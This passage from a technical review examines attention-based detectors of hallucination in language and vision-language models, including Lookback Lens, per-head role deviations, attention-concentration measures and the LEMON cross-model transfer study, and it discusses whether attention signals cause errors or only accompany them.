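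Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, found the same problem in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They measured how much attention each head gives to the image, the system prompt, the user's text and the model's own output. Within one model and task, more attention to the image was associated with hallucination in some heads and with faithful text in others, although a common account holds that these models invent objects when they attend too little to the image. The direction of the association also changed between yes-or-no questions and free captions. Averaging the heads in each layer made hallucination detection worse in every setting.

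Instead of assuming a direction, they recorded how each head behaves on faithful text, which they call its role, and measured departures from that:

$$r = \frac{\pi - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of attention the head currently gives to one source, such as the image, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that share on faithful tokens. Suppose a head normally gives 0.50 of its attention to the image, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If it now gives 0.35, $r$ is −3. If another head normally gives 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and now gives 0.16, its $r$ is +3.

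In the first experiments, on two models and two tasks, a linear classifier trained on these departures had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.99. Shuffling which head each number belonged to lowered performance substantially, so the overall size of the departures isn't enough to reach those scores. A refined version averaged 0.93 across six models and four benchmarks. These scores come from tasks with images and mostly single words, so they aren't comparable with the 0.66 for windows of summaries, but they support keeping heads separate.

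### Does a detector need to explain the error?

Before large language models became common, researchers were already arguing about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied small recurrent networks with an attention layer. The weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged, which makes it hard to claim that the original weights were the reason for the prediction.

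Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one expects of an explanation, and that learned weights can be informative even if other weights give the same prediction. They trained models to make similar predictions with different attention weights, and those weights were less useful than the original ones for guiding a simpler model.

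If low ratios in certain heads reliably accompany false statements, a detector can use those ratios as a warning, whether or not they cause the false statements. The same applies to the detector in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026), which uses attention differently. Van Dijk calls the result a predictive signal and says it doesn't establish a causal relationship.

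Chuang's thesis goes further, stating that models hallucinate about a supplied text because attention fails to weight and integrate the text's tokens properly. This may be true in some cases, but neither the detection scores nor guided decoding shows it. Guided decoding selects among candidate texts without changing how the model attends.

One reason for doubt is that the ratio measures attention to the source as a whole. If the Northgate story also mentions that Sony bought a different firm, a head could put 0.6 of its attention on "Sony" instead of "Northgate" and copy the wrong name, and the ratio would be the same. Sun and colleagues found that heads had usually attended to the relevant passage before a hallucination, which suggests that errors like this, or errors after retrieval, are common.

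The low ratio could also be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. Once the model has written "Sony", the story may contain little that helps it continue the sentence, so heads may attend more to the model's own words. Lookback Lens averages the ratio over a whole span, including tokens after the first wrong word, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations. Measuring the ratio only at the step that produces the first wrong word could test this.

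Whether low attention to the source causes errors or only accompanies them matters for both detection and repair. A signal that only accompanies errors in one task is more likely to disappear in another, and the drop from 0.87 to 0.66 between tasks shows that this can happen. If low attention is only a symptom, forcing heads to attend to the source won't necessarily put the right name in the summary.

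### Other measures of attention

The lookback ratio reduces a head's attention pattern to one number, and later detectors use other information from the pattern. Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features*, use features that describe whether tokens are influential or ignored, whether attention favours particular subsets of tokens, and whether the model draws on a narrow or broad part of the text when it generates a token. A small transformer processes these features in order and labels the hallucinated spans, using the surrounding tokens to locate where an error begins and ends. Ogasa and Arase report better results than strong baselines on tasks with longer inputs, such as summarisation and describing data.

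Van Dijk measures how concentrated each head's attention is. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the head's attention weights and a uniform distribution over the $T$ available tokens:

$$D = \log T - H$$

$H$ is the entropy of the attention weights. With four tokens, a head that gives each token a weight of 0.25 has a divergence of zero, and a head that gives all its weight to one token has a divergence of $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Van Dijk averages the divergence over the answer for each head and trains a logistic regression on these averages to predict whether the answer is right.

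This divergence can distinguish a head that fixes on one source token from a head that scans all of them, even when their lookback ratios are the same. However, it is identical for a head that attends only to one source token and a head that attends only to one generated token, which the lookback ratio can tell apart.

On three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, van Dijk's AUROCs were about 0.84 for trivia questions, 0.78 to 0.80 for questions that combine several facts, and 0.77 to 0.95 for mathematics problems. These tests measure whether an answer is correct, not whether a source supports it, so they don't show that concentration would detect errors in summaries.

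The direction of the signal is again unclear. Van Dijk expected attention to scatter when a model lacks knowledge and to concentrate strongly on misleading tokens when it is wrongly confident. Extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers, but some heads were more concentrated on average in right ones. For trivia questions, removing the 50 heads with the largest coefficients and retraining didn't reduce the score, so many heads carry overlapping information. Attention within the question alone, before the model started its answer, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.77, so some of the signal may reflect how hard the question is.

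Van Dijk's comparisons leave out Lookback Lens but include Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP. ReDeEP scored at least 0.75 in its own tests but 0.49, no better than chance, on van Dijk's multi-fact questions with a Mistral model. Van Dijk took the 0.49 from another paper instead of running the detector again, but it still suggests that a good score on one dataset is weak evidence that a detector will do well on another.

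### Lookback Lens on models it has never seen

Researchers still use Lookback Lens as a baseline. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) tested whether it works on a language model whose hallucinations nobody has labelled, which would save the work of labelling them for each new model. They trained each detector on five of six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 13 billion parameters and tested it on the sixth. The detectors had to identify hallucinated tokens in summaries, answers and texts written from data.

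| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.52 |
| Lookback Lens after matching heads between models | 0.57 |
| Probability of each token | 0.60 |
| LEMON | 0.69 |

Without matching heads between models, Lookback Lens performs close to chance on a different model because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Renumbering them and rearranging the output matrix to match gives a model that computes exactly the same thing. A coefficient for "head 13 in layer 30" therefore has no meaning in a different model. On one hallucinated token, that head had a nearly maximal value in Llama-2-7B and almost none in Mistral-7B. Across all 1,024 head positions, the correlation between the two models was 0.04.

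LEMON, a neural network that treats tokens as points in a graph and attention weights as the links between them, avoids the problem because its output doesn't depend on how the heads in a layer are numbered. A version whose output did depend on the numbering scored 0.59. LEMON also uses the probabilities of the generated tokens, and a version that used only those probabilities scored 0.65, so attention accounts for only part of its lead.

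The matched version of Lookback Lens did worse in Bar-Shalom and colleagues' test than in Chuang and colleagues' transfer from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but much of the gap comes from the unit of text being judged. Chuang and colleagues' transferred detector scored 0.81 on known spans and 0.59 to 0.62 on windows of eight tokens. Bar-Shalom and colleagues judged single tokens and included models from different families, both of which make the task harder.

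None of this shows how Lookback Lens compares with newer detectors when each has labelled examples from the model it will monitor, which is the setting Lookback Lens was designed for. In that setting it still needs little data and computation, with about a thousand labelled responses and one logistic regression. It needs access to the attention weights, so users of most commercial models can't use it. Its published scores come from two Llama-2 models from 2023. A current model makes different and probably subtler mistakes, and the regression would have to be refitted for it.
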